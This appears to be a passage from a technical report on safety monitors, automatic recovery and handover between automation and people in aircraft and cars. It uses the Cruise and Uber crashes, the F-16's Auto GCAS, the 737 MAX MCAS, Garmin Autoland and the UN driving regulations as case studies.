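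People may well switch off a system that intervenes when it doesn't need to. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who took part in a study of the F-16's ground collision avoidance system. The pilot thought that a single false "fly-up" (an automatic climb when the ground poses no threat) would probably be enough to make pilots turn the system off.

Suppose one monitor catches 90% of hazards and raises so few false alarms that crews leave it on. A stricter one catches 99% while it is on, but its false alarms lead crews to switch it off for a fifth of their flying time. If hazards are equally likely throughout, the stricter monitor catches only about 79% of them overall. It catches fewer than the first monitor whenever crews have it off for more than about 9% of the time.

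Brat and Pai suggest that a higher rate of false warnings may be tolerable where the monitor is more critical to safety. This is reasonable if an unnecessary intervention does little harm and nobody can disable the monitor. In Hobbs and colleagues' example of lift doors, failing to detect a person in the doorway is much worse than reopening when nobody is there, and an annoyed passenger can take the stairs. But a fighter pilot loses more from an interruption and can switch the monitor off, so criticality alone cannot determine how strict the monitor should be.

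Waiting for several warnings in a row reduces false alarms by filtering out momentary sensor errors. At ten checks a second, waiting for three warnings adds 0.2 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time, so its trigger threshold has to be set 2 metres earlier.

Relaxing the threshold until the complaints stop is riskier. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that this can conceal declining safety. Interventions become rarer when the controller improves, but also when the monitor starts to miss hazards. To tell which is happening, engineers need records of what happened when the monitor did not intervene as well as when it did. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends reporting false alarms together with response time, safety margins and the success of recoveries.

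False alarms also trigger unnecessary recoveries. If one in 100 of these causes an accident, the monitor in this example causes about one accident every 100,000 hours, which cancels the benefit of preventing the one real hazard.

### Switching smoothly

When the monitor intervenes, the switch replaces one command with another, and an abrupt change can upset the vehicle. F3269 requires designers to deal with the transients, delays and instability that switching may cause. They can phase in the new command, but this delays its full effect. If the drone's brakes take 0.4 seconds to build up to full strength, it travels about 2 metres further before stopping than it would with immediate full braking. The designer must include this extra distance in the threshold.

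The recovery function also has to be ready in advance, but the system seldom uses it, so a fault can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a hidden fault develops on average once in 100,000 hours. If engineers test the function every 1,000 hours, it will be out of order about one time in 200 when it is needed. Testing every 10 hours reduces this to about one in 20,000. Testing before each flight can therefore improve safety more than using a considerably more reliable component.

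Returning control needs similar care, because two controllers that are each stable alone can make a vehicle unstable if control alternates between them too quickly. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum *dwell time*, which keeps the recovery controller in charge for at least a fixed time so that the vehicle can settle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead uses hysteresis, returning control only when the vehicle is well inside the region that the recovery controller can stabilise. A dwell time is simpler, but the vehicle may take longer to settle than the designer expected. Hysteresis relies on the vehicle's state, which is more direct evidence of recovery if the measurements are good.

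The same design has several recovery controllers. It accepts a command from the primary controller only if at least one recovery controller could handle the result, and it can switch between them during a recovery.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Pulling over after a crash sounds like a simple and safe recovery function, but in October 2023 it made a pedestrian's injuries worse.

A driverless taxi operated by Cruise was crossing a San Francisco junction beside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. It then moved to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

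Cruise (2024) published an investigation that includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the taxi had hit, where the impact was and how serious it seemed. Immediately before the impact, the laser sensors that supplied the collision software detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the place where it had stopped.

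In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the investigation's separate timelines into the following sequence.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, later reaching 7.7 miles per hour |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car |
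| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for the last time |

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. The remote staff connected quickly, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise that a person was underneath. It ended the manoeuvre because of the wheel mismatch; otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

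Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the collision. The software carried out a planned response to a situation it had misidentified, so a search for broken components would not have revealed the danger. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky option. He suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so soon. He thinks waiting briefly for remote assistance would have been worth the disruption.

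Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of the driving software and describes an update that would have kept the taxi stationary. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the company estimated that without the update, its cars might seriously endanger someone in this way again once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If the true rate were one in 100 million miles, the chance of even one such collision in that distance would have been about 5%, so a rate closer to one in 10 million miles is easier to believe.

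NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the US road safety regulator closed its investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations, so the closure is weak evidence that the update would have been enough.

### Verifying recovery from every state that can trigger it

Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the recovery function is safe "from any viable system state" once the monitor has called for it. The Cruise collision shows that these states must include ones that the monitor has misread. Pulling over might pass every test that begins with a minor side impact and still be unsafe when, as in that collision, a person is under the car but the software places her beside it. Engineers must therefore verify a recovery from every state in which the system *can* trigger it, including states for which they did not intend it.

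They can meet this rule by making the recovery safe in more states or by preventing it from starting in states where it is unsafe. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system uses the second approach. Hobbs and colleagues report that its requirements put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. For example, the automatic recovery does not start during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. Each exclusion leaves a gap in RTA coverage, so the system has to alert the pilot when the aircraft is too slow for the protection to work.

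Koopman says that a car that has hit something should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. Detecting no one is therefore not enough reason to move. But standing still also needs to be verified as safe, since the car may have stopped on a railway crossing. If remote staff judge such cases, the car has to wait long enough for them to see what has happened, and it still needs a safe response if the connection fails.

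## When the machine takes control from a person

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control without asking the pilot. A fighter diving at 650 knots can't wait for a person to decide what to do, as a stopped car can wait for remote staff. Auto GCAS is designed to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out in a hard turn.

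Engineers first tried to prevent crashes into the ground with warnings. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) give three reasons why these fell short: pilots turned off systems that gave too many needless warnings, an unconscious pilot could not respond, and a conscious one might fly the wrong escape manoeuvre. In 2005 and 2006, a US defence safety council found that ground warnings had not changed the rate of such crashes. It concluded that fighters could meet the Pentagon's target for reducing accidents only with automatic recovery.

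### How Auto GCAS works

The system repeats the same cycle throughout the flight, as Skoog describes in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*:

1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer scans the part of the map that lies ahead, sorts the points by distance and keeps the highest one at each distance. This reduces the landscape to a single profile.
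3. It simulates a recovery from the aircraft's present state. The simulated aircraft carries on for a short delay, rolls to wings level, pulls up at 5 g and climbs away.
4. It compares that path with the profile, allowing for errors in both. If the path would only just clear the ground and the integrity checks find no fault, the computer orders a recovery.
5. The autopilot flies the roll and pull-up, and the pilot gets control back as soon as the danger has passed.

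The boundary is therefore implicit, and the computer considers only one escape maneuver. It ignores the option of turning down an open valley, and it treats a peak off to one side as if it were straight ahead. These simplifications keep the software manageable but can make the computer start a recovery earlier than necessary.

Pilots can switch the system off. According to a Lockheed Martin statement carried by Defence Blog, it also has an override function. A pilot who feels disoriented can trigger a recovery by hand.

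### Acting later than a pilot would

Auto GCAS's requirements rank not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, so engineers had to find out when a recovery becomes a nuisance. Earlier efforts had measured this by height above the ground. In 1997, joint US and Swedish flight tests set out to define it. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

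Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted a recovery only if it was aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground. The same time limit applied to all aircraft, but no fixed height could, because the distance covered in 1.5 seconds depends on speed. An F-16 covers about 500 feet in that time at 200 knots and about 1,650 feet at 650 knots.

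Engineers call this interval the *nuisance budget*, and the system's combined errors have to fit inside it. The map may be wrong, the aircraft may not be exactly where the navigation system puts it, and the real pull-up may differ from the simulated one. If these errors added up to two seconds, a recovery early enough to be safe would be too early for pilots to accept. Given the order of the priorities, the designers would then have had to let some collisions happen.

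*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that test pilots said the system does not act sooner than they would. An alert pilot should therefore have pulled up before it acts. The late trigger also serves as a crude test of fitness to fly, because a pilot who has not pulled up by then probably either has not noticed the danger or cannot react to it.

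Crews began the later flight tests with at least 4 seconds to spare, then cut the margin to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if they became uncomfortable. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. That is strong evidence, but at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560 recoveries, and the result applies only to dives like those the crews flew.

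### The recovery of May 2016

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a pilot from an allied nation lost consciousness in an F-16 during training on 5 May 2016. He was a student and was turning at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The sequence below combines the account by Hobbs and colleagues with figures from the military aviation site Fighter Sweep.

| Altitude | Event |
|---|---|
| Over 17,000 feet | The pilot passes out and the turn becomes a dive |
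| 12,500 feet | His instructor, in another aircraft, tells him by radio to recover |
| 11,000 feet | A cockpit voice warns him about his altitude, and the instructor repeats the order |
| 9,000 feet | The instructor shouts the order a third time |
| 8,760 feet | Auto GCAS starts the recovery at 652 knots |
| About 8,000 feet | The cockpit voice tells him to pull up |

The aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that it fell from 17,000 to 8,000 feet in under 10 seconds. At those speeds, that is barely possible even in a vertical dive, so the fall probably took a little longer. Fighter Sweep reports just under 30 seconds from loss of control to full recovery. The warnings and the instructor's calls had no effect because they needed a conscious pilot to respond.

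This was the system's fourth confirmed save. It has saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, according to the latest count from Air Force researchers (Hobbs and Li, 2023, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft and is presumably older. The page also gives a figure of 98% for the share of such crashes the system can prevent in the F-16, but this is a design target based on past accidents. To calculate a success rate from service, the Air Force would also have to count the crashes that the system failed to prevent and those that happened while it was off.

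The F-35 has had the system since 2019. Seapower's *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Pilots* (2025) reports that the US Navy has tested its own automatic recovery system on older Hornet fighters.

### Why pilots came to trust it

Those pilots all survived only because they had left the system on. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots about what made them willing to do so. The most important factor was that the system didn't raise false alarms. The pilots also valued having seen it work reliably in tests, and they recognised its roll and pull-up from their own training.

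Pilots also liked the display. Two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of recovery, so the pilot can see a takeover coming. Lyons and colleagues worry that a pilot in combat could use the chevrons to judge how low to go, and fly closer to the ground than before. The system's benefit depends on pilots flying as they did without it.

Niedober and colleagues asked how much automation people would be comfortable with on the ten-level scale. Most of the test pilots (65%) and most of the 15 engineers (80%) chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job without asking first and then has to tell the person what it did.

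These studies probably overstate how easily an ordinary squadron would accept the system. The test pilots had seen it work many times and knew the engineers, and Skoog, who managed the project, was a co-author. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) therefore interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. Skoog, quoted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, said that pilots resisted the system for years but changed their minds within weeks of it entering service. That fits the finding about false alarms, because pilots could see for themselves that the system did not intervene unnecessarily.

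### The 737 MAX

Airline pilots had no comparable chance to get to know the software on Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle acceptably when it was close to a stall. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only that sensor and did not compare the reading with that of the second sensor on the other side of the nose.

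MCAS could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds after they let go if the sensor reading was still high. Pulling back on the control column stopped other automatic trim movements but not MCAS.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the false angle-of-attack reading to a replacement sensor with an error of 21 degrees. The crew countered MCAS's nose-down trim more than 20 times without knowing what MCAS was, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. A day earlier, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches, trimmed by hand and reached Jakarta. Their maintenance entry did not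 mention the switches, so the next crew could not learn from it how they had regained control.

Before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, pilots had received a bulletin telling them to use those switches. According to the Ethiopian investigators' 2022 final report, the crew used them but could not move the trim wheel by hand, because the aircraft was flying fast and the air loads on the tail were too high. They turned the electric trim back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

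The Ethiopian report blames MCAS and describes its effect as unrecoverable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed in its comments that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Recovery may have been physically possible, but the NTSB's own earlier finding weakens its argument. Boeing relied on pilots to recover from unwanted MCAS movements, yet the NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested their reactions without simulating the false sensor reading, and so without the other alarms that such a reading sets off. The tests were therefore easier than the failure pilots would have to handle.

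### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes full control of the flight. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). Many of these aircraft carry one pilot and passengers who cannot fly a plane.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) explains how Autoland works. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for a long time, if the aircraft has needed automatic levelling for a while, or if the cabin loses pressure. When it starts by itself, someone on board normally has two minutes to cancel it. The system then picks an airport, broadcasts its plans by radio, lands and brakes to a stop. It cannot detect other aircraft, and it will not abandon the landing if the runway is blocked.

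Autoland faced its first real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. It announced "pilot incapacitation" by radio, but neither pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator's statement, given in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged. They were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure.

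Autoland limited what the pilots could do while they monitored it. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that one of them said on the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. To use another, they would have had to cancel Autoland. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio. The UK notice tells ground staff to assume a medical emergency whenever Autoland activates. Garmin had designed the system's messages for a cabin with no pilot able to fly, so the people preparing for the landing heard a false account of the emergency.

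The King Air's flight manual supplement limits Garmin Autoland to emergencies caused by incapacitation, although King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes it as a tool for other emergencies too. The operator relied on the pilot's legal authority to depart from the rules in an emergency.

The limit has a good technical reason. Garmin's Phil Straub told The Air Current that a flight whose crew is incapacitated has little chance of ending well, and this allowed the company to certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland fails once in 100 landings. It would still give passengers an excellent chance if their only pilot were unconscious, but leaving it on would make the landing ten times more dangerous if the crew could land with a failure rate of one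 in 1,000. The Colorado crew's odds of landing safely themselves were worse than usual, so they may well have been right to leave Autoland on, but one successful landing doesn't prove it.

Garmin says it is learning from the event, and the FAA told The Air Current that it was investigating.

### Comparing the three systems

The table describes MCAS as it was at the time of the accidents.

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS | Autoland |
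|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Navigation data and a terrain map; integrity checks block a recovery if they find a fault | One of two angle sensors, with no comparison | Satellite navigation, radio altimeter and databases; a lower overall reliability standard than for airliners |
| Limits of authority | One hard manoeuvre, ending once the ground is clear | 2.5 degrees of tail movement each time, with no limit on repetition | The rest of the flight, including landing |
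| Override | Override function; pilots can also switch it off beforehand | Trim switches interrupt it; cutout switches stop it but leave only the hand wheel | Autopilot disconnect button, at any time |
| What the person is told | Chevrons show a recovery approaching | Nothing about MCAS itself | Spoken and displayed instructions, written for passengers |
| Return of control | Automatic, after seconds | Pilots keep the other controls throughout, but MCAS can start again | Only if someone cancels; otherwise the flight ends on the runway |

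MCAS did the most damage of the three systems, although it had the smallest task. Auto GCAS can command a far more violent manoeuvre, but the pilot normally loses only a few seconds and some height to a mistaken recovery. A mistaken MCAS command left the aircraft out of trim, and the next command made the trim worse. Boeing's redesign compares the readings from both sensors, lets MCAS act only once each time the angle rises, and keeps its authority low enough for the pilot to hold the nose up with the column.

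### Whether a person must always be able to switch it off

The 737 MAX is the best argument for giving pilots an override. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the cutout switches probably saved everyone on board. It would also be hard to hold the pilot in command responsible for a machine they cannot stop.

The F-16 student survived because the machine acted without him. He would have died if it had needed his consent, but the option to override it would have done him no harm, because he was unconscious and couldn't have used it. His case shows that protection has to work without anyone's approval, though a conscious pilot can still be allowed to cancel it.

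An off switch is more dangerous when it is used before the emergency. If the student had turned Auto GCAS off at take-off, he could not have turned it back on during the emergency. Pilots may have good reasons to turn it off, such as a mission on which an automatic recovery would be harmful, but they may later be in no state to reconsider that choice when they need the protection.

The harder case for an override is a pilot who is awake but mistaken. A disoriented pilot may feel sure that the aircraft is level and that the machine is about to crash it. Whether the override helps then depends on how often the machine is wrong compared with the pilot. Suppose pilots cancel 90% of the machine's mistaken interventions and 2% of its correct ones, and that any mistake by the pilot or the machine is fatal if left uncorrected.

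| Mistaken interventions per 1,000 | Crashes the override prevents | Crashes the override causes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 20 |
| 50 | 45 | 19 |

With these figures, the override saves more lives than it loses if more than about one intervention in 46 is mistaken. If only one mistaken intervention in ten would be fatal, the break-even point rises to nearly one in five. An override is therefore most useful on a system like the original MCAS, which made frequent and often deadly mistakes once the sensor had failed, and least useful on one that rarely acts and does little harm when it acts wrongly. Auto GCAS is closer to the second kind, so the safety case for its override is fairly weak. A better reason to keep the override is that pilots might not accept the system without it. Nobody has published the rates needed to show that it causes more deaths than it prevents.

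An override is also of little use if the pilot cannot fly the aircraft after using it. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches but then could not turn the trim wheel. The King Air crew had a button that would have disconnected the system instantly, but they would then have had to fly the aircraft themselves in cloud and ice, when one thing they wanted was a different radio frequency. Garmin could let a conscious pilot change frequency without cancelling the automatic landing. This would need a separate control, because the company also had to plan for frightened passengers. It put the passengers' radio controls on a touchscreen, away from the button that disconnects the autopilot, so that a passenger calling for help would not press it by mistake.

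## When the machine hands control to a person

The King Air's pilots could leave Autoland on until the aircraft had stopped on the runway. Many other systems sound an alert when they reach their limits, and the pilot or driver has to take over. That person is then the recovery function, and the designer should apply the same requirements as for any other recovery function. The person must be available when the alert sounds, know what is happening, act in time and be capable of the task.

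Engineers who assess an aircraft's hazards must describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. Neogi and colleagues raise three doubts about relying on a pilot: the pilot may have too little time, too little awareness or faded skills. All three apply to a handover. Automation that flies well leaves people little practice, and it tends to hand over control in conditions it could not handle, which are usually difficult for people too.

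Extra time does not solve the other two problems. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea more than four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigators' 2012 final report found that the pilots never recognised that they had stalled the aircraft, although the stall warning sounded repeatedly. The two copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

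A better alert might have helped them understand the situation. Shively (2021), in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, writes that an operator needs to know what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. An alarm that means only "autopilot off" gives only part of the first. But a full explanation takes time to read, and Shively concedes that the right amount of detail depends on how much time the person has. His NASA group tested a ground station that showed the reasons for the diversion airport it recommended. Participants liked it, but their workload ratings fell only from 2.3 to 1.7, a difference that could have been due to chance.

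### How long drivers take

Most measurements of handover come from cars. In *conditionally automated* driving, also called Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. *Takeover time* runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The *time budget* runs from the request to the moment the car reaches a situation the automation cannot handle, such as a blocked lane.

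*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Comparisons within studies show what makes people faster or slower.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
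|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover in the experiment instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

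The figures for closed eyes and for the type of request come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of the time budget is better supported, and it makes average takeover times hard to interpret. Drivers who are given more time take over more slowly because they check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. A very short takeover time may therefore mean the driver was in an emergency. Some of the fastest responses in these studies were also dangerous, with violent braking or steering.

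Other features of the experiments probably make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road. Most of the studies tested each participant more than once, whereas the owner of a reliable car may go months without a request to take over. The averages also excluded drivers who did not react at all. On the other hand, only five of the studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may feel less urgency because they know they can't be hurt.

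*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2025 review, cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Each company's average takeover time was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds. These drivers were probably trained testers who expected to intervene, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

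Recommended time budgets in the same review range from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is the most common choice in experiments, although drivers given seven seconds in the study that made it popular still had a poor grasp of the situation. A longer budget is not always better, because a driver who gets a request long before anything looks wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Comparing the spread with the time budget

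To set a time budget, the designer needs to know the spread among individual drivers, because an average gives little indication of how many will be late. Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but it describes how much the averages differed between experimental conditions, not how much individual drivers differed.

One of the experiments in the 2025 review supplies it. Older drivers who were reading when the request came took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so suppose that they follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The share of drivers whose takeover time $T$ exceeds the budget $B$ is then

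$$P(T > B) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln B - \mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \mu = 1.38,\ \sigma = 0.41,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ follow from the measured mean and standard deviation. The table compares the result with an ordinary bell curve that has the same mean and spread.

| Time budget | Late drivers, ordinary bell curve | Late drivers, long tail |
|---|---|---|
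| 5 s | 36% | 29% |
| 7 s | 7% | 8% |
| 10 s | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 80 |
| 15 s | about 1 in 300 million | about 1 in 1,750 |

About one driver in 12 misses a seven-second budget, even though the average is 4.33 seconds. The two curves nearly agree at seven seconds, so an experiment with 40 drivers could not tell them apart, but at 15 seconds they differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Nobody has tested enough drivers to know the true shape of the tail, so the bottom row only illustrates how much depends on it.

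Even the right-hand column is optimistic, because takeover time ends when the driver first steers or brakes. If the manoeuvre takes three seconds, a ten-second budget leaves seven for taking over, and the share of late drivers rises from about 1% to 8%. Some drivers will not respond at all, and if one in 1,000 is asleep or ill, no budget can bring the failure rate below that.

Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget because crashes come from the extreme cases that averages leave out. They suggest longer-range sensors, practice in taking over, and a ban on handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover request is possible. Those measures would reduce the longest takeover times, but a car would still need a fallback for when the driver fails to respond.

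### UN Regulation 157

International rules already require such a fallback. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver does something else. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. An amendment raised the original speed limit of 60 kilometres per hour to 130 from January 2023 and added rules on changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

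The regulation calls the request to the driver a *transition demand* and sets out what follows.

1. The car signals that the driver must take over and keeps driving. It also switches off any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else, a requirement that the introduction to the amended text, on MarkLines, gives as an example of preventing misuse.
2. Within four seconds the warning becomes more insistent and includes vibration.
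3. If the driver has still not taken over, the car begins a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared in ordinary cases. The driver can take over at any point.
4. Once stationary, the car does not move off again without the driver's input.

After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. It must also respond to an imminent collision itself, by braking or swerving. Under the regulation, the driver is therefore never the recovery function for an emergency that is seconds away, which is sensible given the measured takeover times.

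If the car knows about a problem in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching it. At 130 kilometres per hour, it covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 to stop at the braking limit, so it must make the request at least 524 metres ahead if it holds its speed for those ten seconds. At the original 60 kilometres per hour, 201 metres is enough.

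The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before they are needed. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The car also monitors signs of alertness, such as blinking or deliberate movement. If fewer than two kinds of sign have confirmed the driver's availability in the last 30 seconds, the car gives a warning. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver absorbed in a film can still pass these checks, which show that the driver is awake but not whether they know what is happening on the road.

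A car that stops in a motorway lane reduces the danger from its own failure but creates a new one for the traffic behind it, so Koopman's caution about the term "minimal risk" applies here too.

### The new rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved broader regulations that cover automated driving systems in general, including cars with no driver. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that the rules would take effect in about a month. But the binding version, UN Regulation 185, cannot take effect that soon, because a treaty notification dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

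Regulation 185 contains fewer fixed tests than its predecessor. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, on a *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and on monitoring after sale. This could be an improvement for handovers. A fixed period of ten seconds doesn't account for the driver's alertness, the traffic or the weather, whereas a safety case can address the drivers and roads that the car will meet. A safety case also gives the regulator more to judge, and the manufacturer's choice of data for the tail of the distribution will matter a great deal.

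The experts have also been working out how much a car may rely on having a person in it. The draft guidance separates features that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. Under a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules when they leave the conditions they were built for. Having a person in the driving seat would therefore not justify a worse automatic stop. China's mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, similarly requires a Level 3 car to stop by itself if the driver does not take over, and to be able to change lanes while doing so. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

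### The death in Tempe

All these rules are written for systems in which the machine does the monitoring and the person waits for a request. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) covers ordinary driver assistance, in which the person must watch the road and notice trouble unprompted. Test drivers of automated cars have the same job, and one failed at it in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

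An Uber test car was driving itself at night with one operator on board when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. Its software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

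The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding in such cases, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The audible alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been watching a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the collision. She began to steer just before the car hit Herzberg and braked afterwards.

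Uber had relied on the operator both to monitor the automation and to take over when it failed. It had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the automation was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. It had also removed the second operator from its test cars some months earlier. Managers could review recordings of operators, but the NTSB found that they rarely did.

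The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. That is likely, but a more conscientious operator would not necessarily have solved the problem, because the job was passive monitoring, which people do badly, and Uber had little in place to compensate. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge the company, so most of the legal responsibility fell on the person with the least influence over the design.

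If an alert had sounded at the first detection, an operator who took 2.7 seconds to respond would still have been about 57 metres away, roughly twice the distance needed for a hard stop. But alerts for every object the car could not classify would have sounded constantly, and operators would have learned to ignore them. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began checking operators' attention in real time, both of which allow for the possibility that a human monitor will fail.

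### Asking someone far away

The person who takes over need not be in the vehicle. In *Challenges in Safe Remote Operations*, Goodloe, Neogi and Humphrey distinguish three forms of help. In *remote assistance*, someone supports the vehicle, for example by identifying an object in a camera image. In *remote management*, someone must authorize the vehicle to continue, as when a drone waits for permission to use a different landing site. *Remote control* ranges from occasional guidance to steering the vehicle over a communication link that adds delay.

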